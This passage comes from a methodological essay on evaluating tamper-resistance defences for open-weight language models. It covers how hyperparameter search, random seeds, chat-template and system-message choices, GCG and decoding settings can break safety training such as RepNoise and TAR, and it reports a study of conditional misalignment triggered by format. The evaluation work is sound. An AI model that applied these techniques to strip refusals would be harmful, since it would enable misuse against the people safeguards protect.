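If a program draws settings at random, the formula for repeated tries from the first section gives its chance of finding a strong attack. Call a setting "strong" if it is among the most harmful 5% of the settings in the search space. The chance that 40 random trials include at least one is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%.

For the most harmful 1%, the chance is only 33%, and it would take 299 trials to raise it to 95%.

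The utility limit makes the search harder. Suppose half of all settings damage the model too much to count. The best 5% of the acceptable settings are then only 2.5% of all settings, and the chance of finding one in 40 random trials drops to 64%. Optuna should usually do better than random search because it uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. However, TamperBench has it maximize only the StrongREJECT score and applies the utility limit afterwards, so Optuna can run many trials on settings that score high but damage the model too much to count.

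Even so, 40 trials would catch some of the mistakes in earlier evaluations. RepNoise, for example, failed at a learning rate of 0.0003, which its paper's main test did not include. TamperBench samples learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about a tenth of random draws fall between 0.0002 and 0.0004. With 40 draws, there is over a 98% chance that at least one falls in that range.

A search can't find settings outside its search space, however many trials it runs. TamperBench's search leaves out warmup, although the toolkit supports it and the schedule that broke TAR included it. This omission may account for some of the 0.12 by which TAR lowered the worst-case score. Hossain and colleagues checked two of their fixed choices in a separate experiment on an undefended model. Adding other optimizers to the search didn't produce stronger attacks, but raising the number of harmful examples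 from 64 to 3,000 increased the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

Covering a larger search space would take more trials. Casper and colleagues consider exhaustive testing too resource-intensive and point out that nobody yet knows in general which attack settings an evaluator needs to test. For now, an evaluator can at least include every setting that has broken a similar defence before.

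### Why the winner needs a retest

A search can also overstate the harm. Each measured score contains some noise, so the highest of 40 scores tends to be one that noise pushed upwards. The same selection effect makes a defence look stronger than it is when its developers publish their best run.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose all 40 settings are equally harmful, with a true score of μ, and each measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. The expected value of the highest score is then about

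μ + 2.16σ.

If an evaluation has 100 prompts and the true ASR is 50%, the measured ASR has a standard deviation of five percentage points, so the best of 40 results will average about 61%. Taking the maximum over several attacks increases this inflation. TamperBench's worst-case score for a model comes from 321 runs (eight attacks with 40 trials each and one with a single run). If all 321 runs were equally harmful, the inflation would be about 2.9 standard deviations.

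In practice the inflation is usually smaller. If one setting is much more harmful than the rest, it will get the highest score without any luck. Using the same prompts in every trial also reduces the inflation, because an unusually easy set of prompts raises every setting's score, not just one.

Scoring the winner again on prompts that played no part in the search removes the upward bias, although the new score can still be too high or too low. If the evaluator keeps the altered model from the winning trial, the retest needs little compute and no further training. Repeating the training as well would instead test whether the settings work reliably. An attacker can keep using a model from a lucky training run indefinitely, but gains nothing from a score that was high because of luck with the evaluator's prompts.

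Hossain and colleagues choose the winning run by its StrongREJECT score and report that same score without a retest. This hardly affects their main conclusion, since several different attacks averaged around 0.8 across the models. But it does mean that readers can't use small differences, such as 0.87 versus 0.88, to judge which model is safer.

The utility check has the same problem. With 560 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the limit allows a drop of only 4.5 points. For the TAR model, the limit is 1.8 points and the standard error is 1.6. Some runs will therefore pass or fail by chance, and the winning run may be one that passed by chance. The fresh test should also include new capability questions for this reason.

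OpenAI's test of gpt-oss shows how to keep training data separate from test data. To measure hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues used security exercises that require the model to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. They trained the model on high-school and college-level exercises and some with no stated level. They used a second collection to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final measurement.

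### Defences built for weaker attacks

One objection to TamperBench is that it tested the failed defences against attacks they were never claimed to stop. Several of these defences are meant for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers fine-tune the model on their own data. A few harmful examples may slip into that data, but the company controls how long the training lasts.

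Hossain and colleagues tested this case with a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. They first searched for the version of the attack that most damaged the undefended model. They then tuned the settings of two defences against that version, and searched again for the best attack on each tuned defence. The last search matters because a defence tuned against one attack may still be vulnerable to others. It also means that they searched settings for both the attack and the defence, unlike the RepNoise study.

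One of the two defences was Booster, which simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and trains the model to gain as little as possible from it. Tuning Booster lowered the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The other defence, a simplified version of TAR, lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also did less damage to the model's general ability than the untuned one.

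These results are useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. They don't apply to a model anyone can download, because the developer can't limit the number of steps or the share of harmful data. Against full-strength LoRA attacks, every version of both defences ended at 0.82 or higher.

### Long attacks with few variations

Filtering the training data may offer stronger protection, since it aims to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material, which an attacker would then have to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out documents likely to teach dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, or about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

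They attacked the filtered models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues used against TAR. The filtered models withstood this better than models with the other defences in the study, by more than a factor of ten according to the team.

O'Brien and colleagues ran long attacks but varied them very little. All four fine-tuning runs in the main test used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 16. Two trained all the weights and two used LoRA. The team also tried mixing in encyclopedia text, which didn't strengthen the attack. Their plots show only the mean and standard deviation of the four runs, so readers can't see the worst one. In a side experiment with models that had also trained on false biology, warmup stabilised the attack and made it slightly more successful. They acknowledge that other attacks would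 probably recover more.

So the evidence supports a claim about 10,000 steps at one learning rate. There is good reason to expect durability under other attack settings, since fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge that the model never had, but only a search over those settings would test this. One attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Forty such attacks would take about 1,360 processor-hours, less than a tenth of the processor-hours used to train one of the models.

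OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. For gpt-oss, the company roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and did the same with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction. The two then did about equally well on biology tests. The two findings are compatible, because halving some datasets is much milder than removing nearly everything on a subject.

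Even 10,000 steps is a modest barrier in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think getting good training data may be harder, since the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would delay an attacker for long.

### Steps and examples

Part of the gap TamperBench describes between reported and confirmed durability may be a difference in units. TamperBench gives both figures in steps, but the review it cites, by Casper and colleagues, contrasts thousands or tens of thousands of *examples* with several hundred *steps*. At a batch size of 64, 300 steps already cover 19,200 examples.

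Counting training examples instead of steps can reverse a comparison between attacks. In a list of earlier attacks that O'Brien and colleagues compiled, the longest ran for 3,000 steps but used one example per step. The attacks of Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps with 64 examples per step, so they processed about 21 times as many examples.

TAR's developers counted steps in both their original and revised claims, so the case of TAR doesn't depend on the choice of unit. Casper and colleagues also report that ordinary safety training and unlearning methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps. Still, researchers who claim durability should report the number of steps, the batch size, the number of distinct examples and, preferably, the amount of compute.

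### When poor settings exaggerate the harm

Searching for the worst case is a good way to model a deliberate attacker but a poor way to model accidental damage. A developer who adapts a model for customer service chooses settings that make it good at customer service. TamperBench's two benign attacks use harmless text, but the search still picks the settings that do the most damage, so their scores show how bad an accident could be and are only weak evidence of how bad one usually is.

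*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* warned in 2023 that careless settings could worsen the damage from harmless data. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes much of the damage to such settings. On Llama models fine-tuned with three common instruction datasets, better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut the share of unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%, while the models stayed as useful. The study counted unsafe answers by matching keywords, which can be very inaccurate, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

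The length of training can also mislead an evaluator. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on several tasks and measured safety after each of five passes through the data. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. In the two eight-billion-parameter models, it ended close to where it had started. Task accuracy was usually highest at the end, so a developer would most likely use the final version. An evaluator who stopped after one pass would have reported more harm than the developer would see.

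Training settings that improve task performance can also reduce safety. *DataRx* (2026) compared learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002 on three models. The higher rate generally gave better task accuracy but did considerably more damage to safety. A developer who tunes for accuracy would then choose the more harmful setting, and a study that used only the lower rate would understate the risk. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings by task accuracy, as a developer would, and then measuring the safety of the resulting model.

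## Repeating the attack with different random seeds

Evaluators also have to decide how many times to run an attack. Two runs with the same settings can produce different models because training involves chance. Qi and colleagues reran published attacks on RepNoise and TAR with five random seeds each, using the original teams' code and released models. The most successful of the five runs usually undid most or all of the protection.

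### Where chance enters a fine-tuning run

In an attack that trains all of the model's weights, the randomness comes mainly from the order of the training examples. The software normally shuffles the examples and then trains on them in batches. Each update starts from the weights that the last one produced, so the same examples in a different order lead to different final weights.

An attack that adds new weights also needs starting values for them. LoRA adds matrices in pairs, and the software usually fills one with random numbers and the other with zeros. Some runs also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Tamirisa and colleagues used a dropout rate of 5% in their LoRA attacks on TAR.

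The seed fixes all of these choices, but it doesn't control the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers in parallel. Because of rounding, the total depends slightly on that order, which can change from run to run. Two runs with the same seed may therefore differ in the last decimal places, and further training can magnify the difference.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) paired each set of starting values with each data order on four language tasks. Changing only one of these caused nearly as much variation in results as changing both. On three of the tasks, some runs failed, doing about as well as always giving the most common answer.

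*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for small models trained from scratch. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting values varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five models, so the differences between them mean little. Still, fixing one source of chance seems to leave most of the variation. The paper also cites earlier findings that a very small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation in a model's final loss. Hardware noise could therefore matter too, though Qi and colleagues did not measure it separately.

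An attack's score varies with the random seed, so the result of a single run may not be typical, even if fixing the seed makes it repeatable. An attacker can rerun the attack with new seeds as often as the budget allows and keep the most harmful model.

### RepNoise with shuffling turned on

In the original test of RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues' code presented the training examples in a fixed order and used greedy decoding, so repeating an attack would have given essentially the same score. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling by changing one option in the code, and ran each attack five times. For this comparison, they kept the original trainer, data, learning rates, greedy decoding and harmfulness classifier.

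At learning rates of 0.00006 and 0.00008, the most harmful of the five defended models scored almost the same under attack as the undefended model. The published scores were within the range of the five runs, and turning shuffling back off reproduced them. Another team that ran the original code unchanged would have confirmed the published result without learning that a different data order could break the defence.

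Repeating the attack is cheap. Rosati and colleagues report that an attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes on four graphics processors, which they estimate would cost 1.40 Canadian dollars to rent for an hour. Five attempts would cost about 7 Canadian dollars if each were billed for a full hour.

Rosati and colleagues had themselves noticed that the seed mattered. An appendix gives harmfulness scores for RepNoise with three seeds, shown here beside the undefended model's scores from the main test:

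| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00006 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

With two of the three seeds, RepNoise gave no protection against the attack in the last row. The main results used seed 42.

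Rosati and colleagues don't say whether the seed in this table was for training the defence or for the attack. It was probably for the defence, since the neighbouring tables vary the defence's settings and the attack code did not shuffle its data. If so, training RepNoise again may produce a model with no real protection, and repeating the attack on a well-protected copy may break it.

They write that they picked 42 at random and did not optimise it. Some practitioners believe that 42 is a lucky seed, but *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found no seed that was best across tasks. A bigger concern is that Rosati and colleagues used seed 42 for all experiments unless they stated otherwise, apparently including their long search for the defence's other settings. Such a search can find settings that happen to work with one seed, which may be why other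 seeds did so much worse.

### TAR and an overridden seed

The TAR team set their code to shuffle the data, but Qi and colleagues found that a library function that prepares training data could put the examples back in sequential order or replace the user's seed with a default. They avoided both problems by shuffling the examples before passing them to the library.

They then ran three of the original attacks five times each. Before any attack, the model answered about 25% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly, no better than guessing. The TAR paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for every attack. The original model scored about 71% before unlearning. As with RepNoise, the published figures were reproducible, since they lay within the range of the reruns, but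 they were misleading because each showed only one possible outcome of an attack that could also succeed.

Tamirisa and colleagues also found that, because of the default seed, every data order in their original tests had also been used in the simulated attacks during training. The tests therefore could not show whether the defence would hold against an order it had not been trained on.

After correcting the code, they ran a 1,000-step attack with five different data orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in all five runs and varied more after that. A 500-step test can therefore make the seed look unimportant even though it matters a good deal in a longer attack.

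The revised results use 500-step attacks and average each one over three seeds. This is better than a single run, but an average can still hide a successful attack. If three runs ended at 25%, 25% and 70%, the published average would be 40%, but an attacker would keep the model that scored 70%.

The threat model's compute budget should also cover repeated attempts. An attacker with enough compute for one of the 5,000-step runs in the original TAR paper could instead do five 1,000-step runs with different seeds at the same batch size.

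### Smaller differences without a defence

Fraser and colleagues measured how much the seed matters when a developer fine-tunes an ordinary model on harmless data. They trained two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two public sets of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They used five seeds for each combination and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 saved versions. The other 50 of the study's 150 versions come from the control experiment, in which they trained the Llama model on its own answers.

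The widest spread in the study came from the Llama model after four passes through the Dolly dataset. The same training recipe gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 test prompts. Random sampling of the answers, at a temperature of 0.7, also contributed to the difference.

The seed did not affect the study's main finding, since fine-tuning on the two datasets made both models substantially more harmful in every case. It mattered more for finer comparisons, such as the effect of temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models slightly more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with only one of these models might have concluded the opposite.

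These differences are small compared with those in the RepNoise table, where the score for one attack ranged from 0.11 to 0.77. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning always pushes an undefended model in the same direction, and the seed only affects how far it goes. With a defended model, an attack may either break the defence or fail, so a small early difference can decide the outcome. The spread for an undefended model is therefore a poor guide to how many seeds are needed to test a defence.

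### How often one run misses a working attack

Suppose an attack breaks a defence on 30% of seeds. A single run then has a 70% chance of failing and making the model look robust. Five independent runs all fail with probability

0.7^5 ≈ 17%.

So about one evaluation in six would still miss the attack after five tries. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

| Share of seeds on which the attack works | One run misses it | Three runs miss it | Five runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
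|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 5 |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 9 |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 299 |

If each run of an attack succeeds with probability q, an attacker needs an average of 1/q runs to succeed once, or about 3.3 when q is 30%. A defence that fails on 30% of seeds therefore roughly triples the average cost of the attack, assuming the attacker can tell when a run has worked. At the rental price Rosati and colleagues give, the cost rises from 1.40 to about 4.70 Canadian dollars.

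### Mean, range or maximum

For accidental damage, the evaluator should report the mean, along with the range to show how far a single run might stray from it.

For a deliberate attack, the evaluator should report the attack's most successful result over several seeds, as Qi and colleagues recommend, because defenders can't control which seeds attackers use. The evaluator should still retest the model that produced that result on new prompts, since luck can inflate the highest score.

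The highest score should also be reported with the number of runs, because it tends to rise as runs are added. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of five 1.16, and the highest of twenty 1.87. A defence tested with three seeds will therefore tend to look safer than an equally good one tested with twenty. A fair comparison uses the same number of seeds for every model, including the undefended one.

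With only a few runs, it is best to list every score, which takes hardly any more space than a mean or range. For the strongest attack in the RepNoise table, the mean of the three scores is 0.54, which isn't close to any of them. The range of 0.11 to 0.77 doesn't show that two of the three scores were near the top.

Comparing two methods of safety training requires both the mean and the spread of their results across seeds. *DACE* (2026), which introduces a method that trains an attacker and a defender against each other, lists the results for three seeds along with their mean and standard deviation. The method's main safety advantages over a rival method, MAGIC, are ten to a hundred times larger than the variation between seeds. *DACE* treats smaller differences, such as those in following instructions, as noise. But it repeats the training for only one of its three models, and most of its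 other tables come from single runs.

The seeds in *DACE* are used to train the defence, and the developer controls that training. A developer may reasonably train a defence with ten seeds and release only the most robust model, because that is the only one an attacker can download. But the chosen model's score will tend to be too favourable because it was the basis for choosing the model, so the developer should attack the model again with new attack seeds. Anyone who claims that the training method itself is reliable should report all ten results, since another team using it may get a weaker model.

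### What five seeds cannot show

An attack can fail on five random seeds and still work on many others. If it works on 45% of seeds, it has about a 5% chance of failing all five times, so by the usual 95% standard, five failures rule out only success rates above about 45%. Five seeds are enough to expose a defence that fails often, as they did with RepNoise and TAR, but they can easily miss one that fails occasionally.

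A handful of seeds can miss rare runs that behave very differently from the rest. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes earlier work that trained language models repeatedly from scratch. Most runs followed a similar course, but a few were clear outliers. A standard deviation calculated from five ordinary runs would not show that such outliers can occur.

Running more seeds doesn't make up for poor attack settings. When results vary widely between seeds, the attack may be unstable, and stabilising it can be more useful than repeating it. For example, a longer warmup and a decaying learning rate stabilised one of the attacks on TAR. Running the original attack with many seeds would probably also have exposed TAR's weakness, but the attack would have looked less reliable than it could be.

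Cost limits how many runs a team can repeat. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cost Fraser and colleagues $17.42 per model on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, so they repeated only the Alpaca runs with different seeds. They ask reviewers to remember that a team may have to choose between one run on each of five models and five runs on one model.

An evaluator testing a claim of worst-case robustness can save money by running the seeds one at a time and stopping at the first clearly successful attack. The full set of runs is needed only if the defence keeps holding or the evaluator also wants to estimate how often it fails.

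## Formatting the test prompts

Leaving the chat template out of the test prompts, or using a different version of it, can make the same model look much safer or much less safe.

### What the software adds to a question

Suppose someone asks a Llama 3 chat model, "How long should I boil an egg?" The chat template begins with a marker for the start of the text. A label then introduces the system message, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the model, such as "You are a helpful assistant." An end marker closes that message. The user's question follows in the same format, with a label before it and an end marker after it. The template finishes with a label for the assistant's turn, and the model writes its answer from there.

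*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) prints the templates of the Llama 3, Qwen and Phi-3.5 model families. The templates have much the same parts but use different markers. Some models' templates also insert the current date, so a test repeated a month later may use a slightly different prompt.

The developer chooses the prompt format for safety training, the attacker for fine-tuning, and the evaluator for the test, so the three formats may differ. In the RepNoise study, for example, Rosati and colleagues tested a chat model with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels and no chat template. Qi and colleagues kept that layout in their main retest to make the results comparable.

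### How TAR's first release seemed to lose its knowledge

The standard WMDP test sends each multiple-choice question without a chat template. The software compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model doesn't need to write an answer. The first release of the TAR model scored 24% on the biosecurity questions this way, about the same as guessing.

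Qi and colleagues repeated the test with and without the chat template and the beginning-of-text marker. All the scores below come from token probabilities.

| Prompt format | No defence | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71% | 24% | 28% |
| Question with beginning marker | 73% | 40% | 24% |
| Chat template without beginning marker | 57% | 30% | 25% |
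| Chat template with beginning marker | 50% | 35% | 25% |

The template and marker together raised the first release's score by 11 points. The marker alone raised it by 16, although it carries no information about biology.

With the template, the model mostly wrote free text that didn't necessarily start with an answer letter, so the probabilities of the four letters didn't reliably show which option it chose. Qi and colleagues had both GPT-4o and people read the full answers and identify the chosen option. Both methods put accuracy above 45%, even though answers with no identifiable choice counted as wrong. About half of the rise from 24% to over 45% came from the prompt format, and the rest came from reading the full answers.

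The undefended model had not unlearned anything, but its score fell from 71% to 50% when Qi and colleagues added the template and marker while still relying on token probabilities. An evaluator who used that combination on an unlearned model could therefore mistake a formatting problem for lost knowledge.

Other work has found the same weakness in this scoring method. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities often misrepresent the answers chat models write and are more sensitive to the prompt format than those answers are. In *Look at the Text* (2024), models generally scored higher on a general knowledge test when the researchers scored the written answers instead.

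The TAR team released the second version after finding a lot of biology in the first version's retain set. With the biology removed, accuracy stayed near 25% in every format, including when GPT-4o or people read the answers.

But the second version often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues measured this on 100 basic biology questions using perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text less predictable. The answers' average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first version and 16.4 for the second.

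The second version was still sensitive to format on other tasks. On a programming test, it solved 21% of the problems without the beginning marker and none with it, while the undefended model solved about 55% either way. An evaluator checking whether an attack preserved a model's general ability could therefore get the wrong answer because of a single marker.

Qi and colleagues tried both formats and reported the one more favourable to TAR. On SORRY-Bench, the second release complied with 32% of harmful requests with the marker and 39% without it. The undefended model complied with only 22%, so reporting 32% was a sensible way to show that TAR weakened refusals even in its better format, but the relevant figure for a worst-case claim is 39%.

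### System messages

A missing system message can make an attack look weaker than it is. Beyer and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. They ran the attack in six setups that a competent researcher might use. They used 100 prompts and counted a prompt as broken if any attempt during the search succeeded.

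The ASR was between 71% and 85% in the five setups with a system message and 47% in the one without. The five differed in more than format, since some changed which characters the attack could use or stored the model's weights less precisely. Replacing the template that Meta recommends with the default one from Hugging Face raised the ASR from 77% to 85%. With 100 prompts, chance could explain that difference, but not the 30-point drop from removing the system message.

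*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) found the opposite for an older Meta model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. As judged by GPT-4, attacks succeeded 92% of the time with no system message, 82% with one about being helpful, and 51% with Meta's original message, which emphasised safety. Meta has since stopped recommending the original message because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. A test that still includes it will overstate how safe the model is in current use.

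Safety messages don't always help either. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models connected to outside tools, found that a safety message lowered the ASR for seven of nine proprietary models but raised it for all four open-weight models. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) switched a safety message and other parts of the prompt on and off for seven open-weight models. Even small changes could make a statistically significant difference to the ASR. So an evaluator can't assume that leaving out the system message makes a test stricter.

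### An invisible token that weakens an attack

Beyer and colleagues also describe a formatting error that is hard to notice. GCG searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a compliant target such as "Sure, here". Llama 2 starts every answer with a token that stands for a space, but the software that splits text into tokens doesn't add this token to the target, even with the correct template. The researcher has to insert it by hand.

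If the prompt omits the token, the search has to make the model skip a token that it almost always produces, and much of the search is wasted on this. After 250 steps, the attack success rate (ASR) was 91% with the token and 63% without it.

The program gives no error message, and the space usually disappears when the software turns the tokens back into text, so the answers look normal and the model seems harder to attack. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the target with the model's real answers token by token. This takes a few minutes per model, far less time than the attack.

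### Fine-tuning in one format and testing in another

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave the clearest early demonstration that prompt format affects the measured damage from fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics in five formats and tested each resulting model in all five. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 400 harmful requests for the model trained with chat markers and no system message, averaged over three seeds.

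| Test format | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 12% | 34% |
| Plain text with an instruction layout | 16% | 34% |
| Chat markers (same as in training) | 3% | 11% |
| Chat markers with the instruction layout | 5% | 21% |
| Chat markers with a safety message | 0% | 1% |

Depending on the test format, an evaluator could report that the fine-tuning had done almost no damage or that a third of harmful requests now succeeded.

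The damage also depended on the training format. When Lyu and colleagues included the safety message in both training and testing, the ASR rose from 0% to 18%. When they left it out of training and added it only for the test, the ASR was 1%, and accuracy on the mathematics problems was 30% instead of 34%. They recommend the second approach to developers who fine-tune a model and then run it for customers. It does not protect against someone who has the weights, who can delete the message.

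*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. It used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger one gives to each token. The researchers trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models this way on harmless instructions, with or without the chat template. When they tested the trained models in the chat format, training with the template had damaged refusals more than training without it in all three families.

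In one of their results, the test format also changes the conclusion. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, the original Llama model had an ASR of 12% in the chat format and 35% without it. After distillation without the template, the figures were 30% and 33%. Distillation therefore seems to have made the model much less safe when tested in the chat format and slightly safer when tested without it. The 30% figure may not be reliable, because it dropped to 11% when Budathoki and colleagues changed only the format given to the larger model. But the original model's scores alone show that a before-and-after comparison has to use the same format both times.

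They also removed individual parts of the template from the prompts given to the original models, with these effects on the HarmBench ASR:

| Model | Full template | No start or end markers | No user or assistant labels | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 16% | 22% | 36% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 16% | 18% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 18% | 32% | 49% | 32% |

Every removal raised the ASR. One plausible reason is that these models learned to refuse in conversations that contained the markers and labels, so refusal partly depends on them.

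However, a higher ASR without the template doesn't always mean more harm. In an experiment in *ASCII Attack* (2026), bypassing the template garbled about three quarters of the answers, and most of the answers that the judges counted as successful attacks were garbled. An evaluator who removes the template needs to discard garbled answers before calculating the ASR.

### When the test looks like the training data

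A system message can also bring out behaviour that a standard test misses. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary chat and code with hidden security flaws. Earlier research had found that training on such code alone can make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

The models trained on the mixtures seemed almost unaffected. With up to 90% flawed code in the training data, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were malicious, and at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the same questions with a system message that told the models to answer in the form of a piece of Python code but contained no harmful request. With only 20% flawed code in the training data, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were now malicious.

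This experiment measured malicious answers to harmless questions rather than compliance with harmful requests, but the lesson for test design is the same. An evaluator who knows what the fine-tuning data looked like should format at least one version of the test the same way.

### Which formats to include

The right set of formats depends on who controls the prompt. If a company runs the model on its own servers and fixes the template and system message, the evaluator should test that exact format. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change all of it, so the test should cover at least:

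- the developer's template with the recommended system message, if there is one
- the same template without a system message
- the question alone, with and without the beginning-of-text marker
- the format of the fine-tuning data
- any reasoning mode that the user can switch on or off.

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and turning this mode on or off can change how often their answers are unsafe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched it on and off in four sizes of Qwen3 without changing the weights. In all four, the share of unsafe final answers was 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points higher with reasoning on. They judged the reasoning separately because it can contain harmful help even when the final answer is a refusal.

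For multiple-choice tests of unlearning, the evaluator should also read the written answers instead of relying on token probabilities. The evaluator should run every test on the undefended model in every format, since otherwise they can't tell whether the defence or the format caused an effect.

An evaluation of deliberate attacks on an open-weight model should report the highest ASR from any format that still produces coherent answers, and confirm it on new prompts. For accidental harm, results in the developer's recommended format are the best guide to what ordinary users will experience.

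None of this requires more fine-tuning. Running the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts in six formats takes 2,640 answers per model, with one answer per prompt. The evaluator should also save the exact tokens the model received for at least one complete prompt per format. Beyer and colleagues ask researchers to document their templates because differences between them are a common reason published results are hard to compare.

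## Sampling the model's answers

The evaluator has to choose a decoding method and how many answers to collect for each prompt. A model that always refuses under greedy decoding may give a harmful answer when it samples, as chat products normally do. Some safety tests still relied on greedy decoding in 2026. For example, *When Choices Become Risks*, which tests harmful requests in multiple-choice form, used temperature 0 for every model that allowed it.

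### How decoding settings change the odds

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws one at random. Before the draw, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable token even more likely to be drawn, and a temperature above 1 makes it less likely.

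Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request and has only four possible first words. "Sure" always leads to a harmful answer, and the other three always lead to refusals.

| Decoding | "Sorry" | "I" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | At least one "Sure" in 100 answers |
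|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 63% |
| Temperature 2 | 56.5% | 24.5% | 12.6% | 6.3% | 99.9% |
| Temperature 1, top-k of 3 | 80.8% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 84.2% | 15.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This model refuses every time under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, it gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and that rate stays the same unless someone changes the prompt, the settings or the weights. The greedy test would give the same result if the rate were one in a million or 40%.

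The last column uses the first section's formula for repeated tries, which assumes independent samples. At temperature 1, it gives 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real answers are longer, and a model can start or stop refusing partway through, but the first few words matter a lot. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a set of harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of its 91 refusals began with the same few words. At temperature 2, 43% of the sampled answers to the refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, although about half of those only used a different refusal phrase.

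The settings also affect each other. With a top-p of 0.97, the model in the table can't choose "Sure" at temperature 1, because the other three words cover 99% of the probability. Software usually applies the temperature before top-p, and at temperature 2 those three words cover only about 94%, so the model can choose "Sure". A paper that reports the temperature without top-p and top-k therefore leaves out information readers need.

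### What repeated sampling has uncovered

The best-known early demonstration is *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, by Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2024). They tested 11 open models with 49 decoding settings, each with and without a system prompt. According to Howard and colleagues' summary, changing the decoding settings alone substantially raised the rate of harmful answers.

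Choosing the most harmful setting separately for each prompt can exaggerate the effect of the settings, because it also gives the attacker 49 tries. If every setting had the same 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one of the 49 answers would be harmful 92% of the time. To find out whether the settings matter, an evaluator can compare the result with 49 samples at the default settings.

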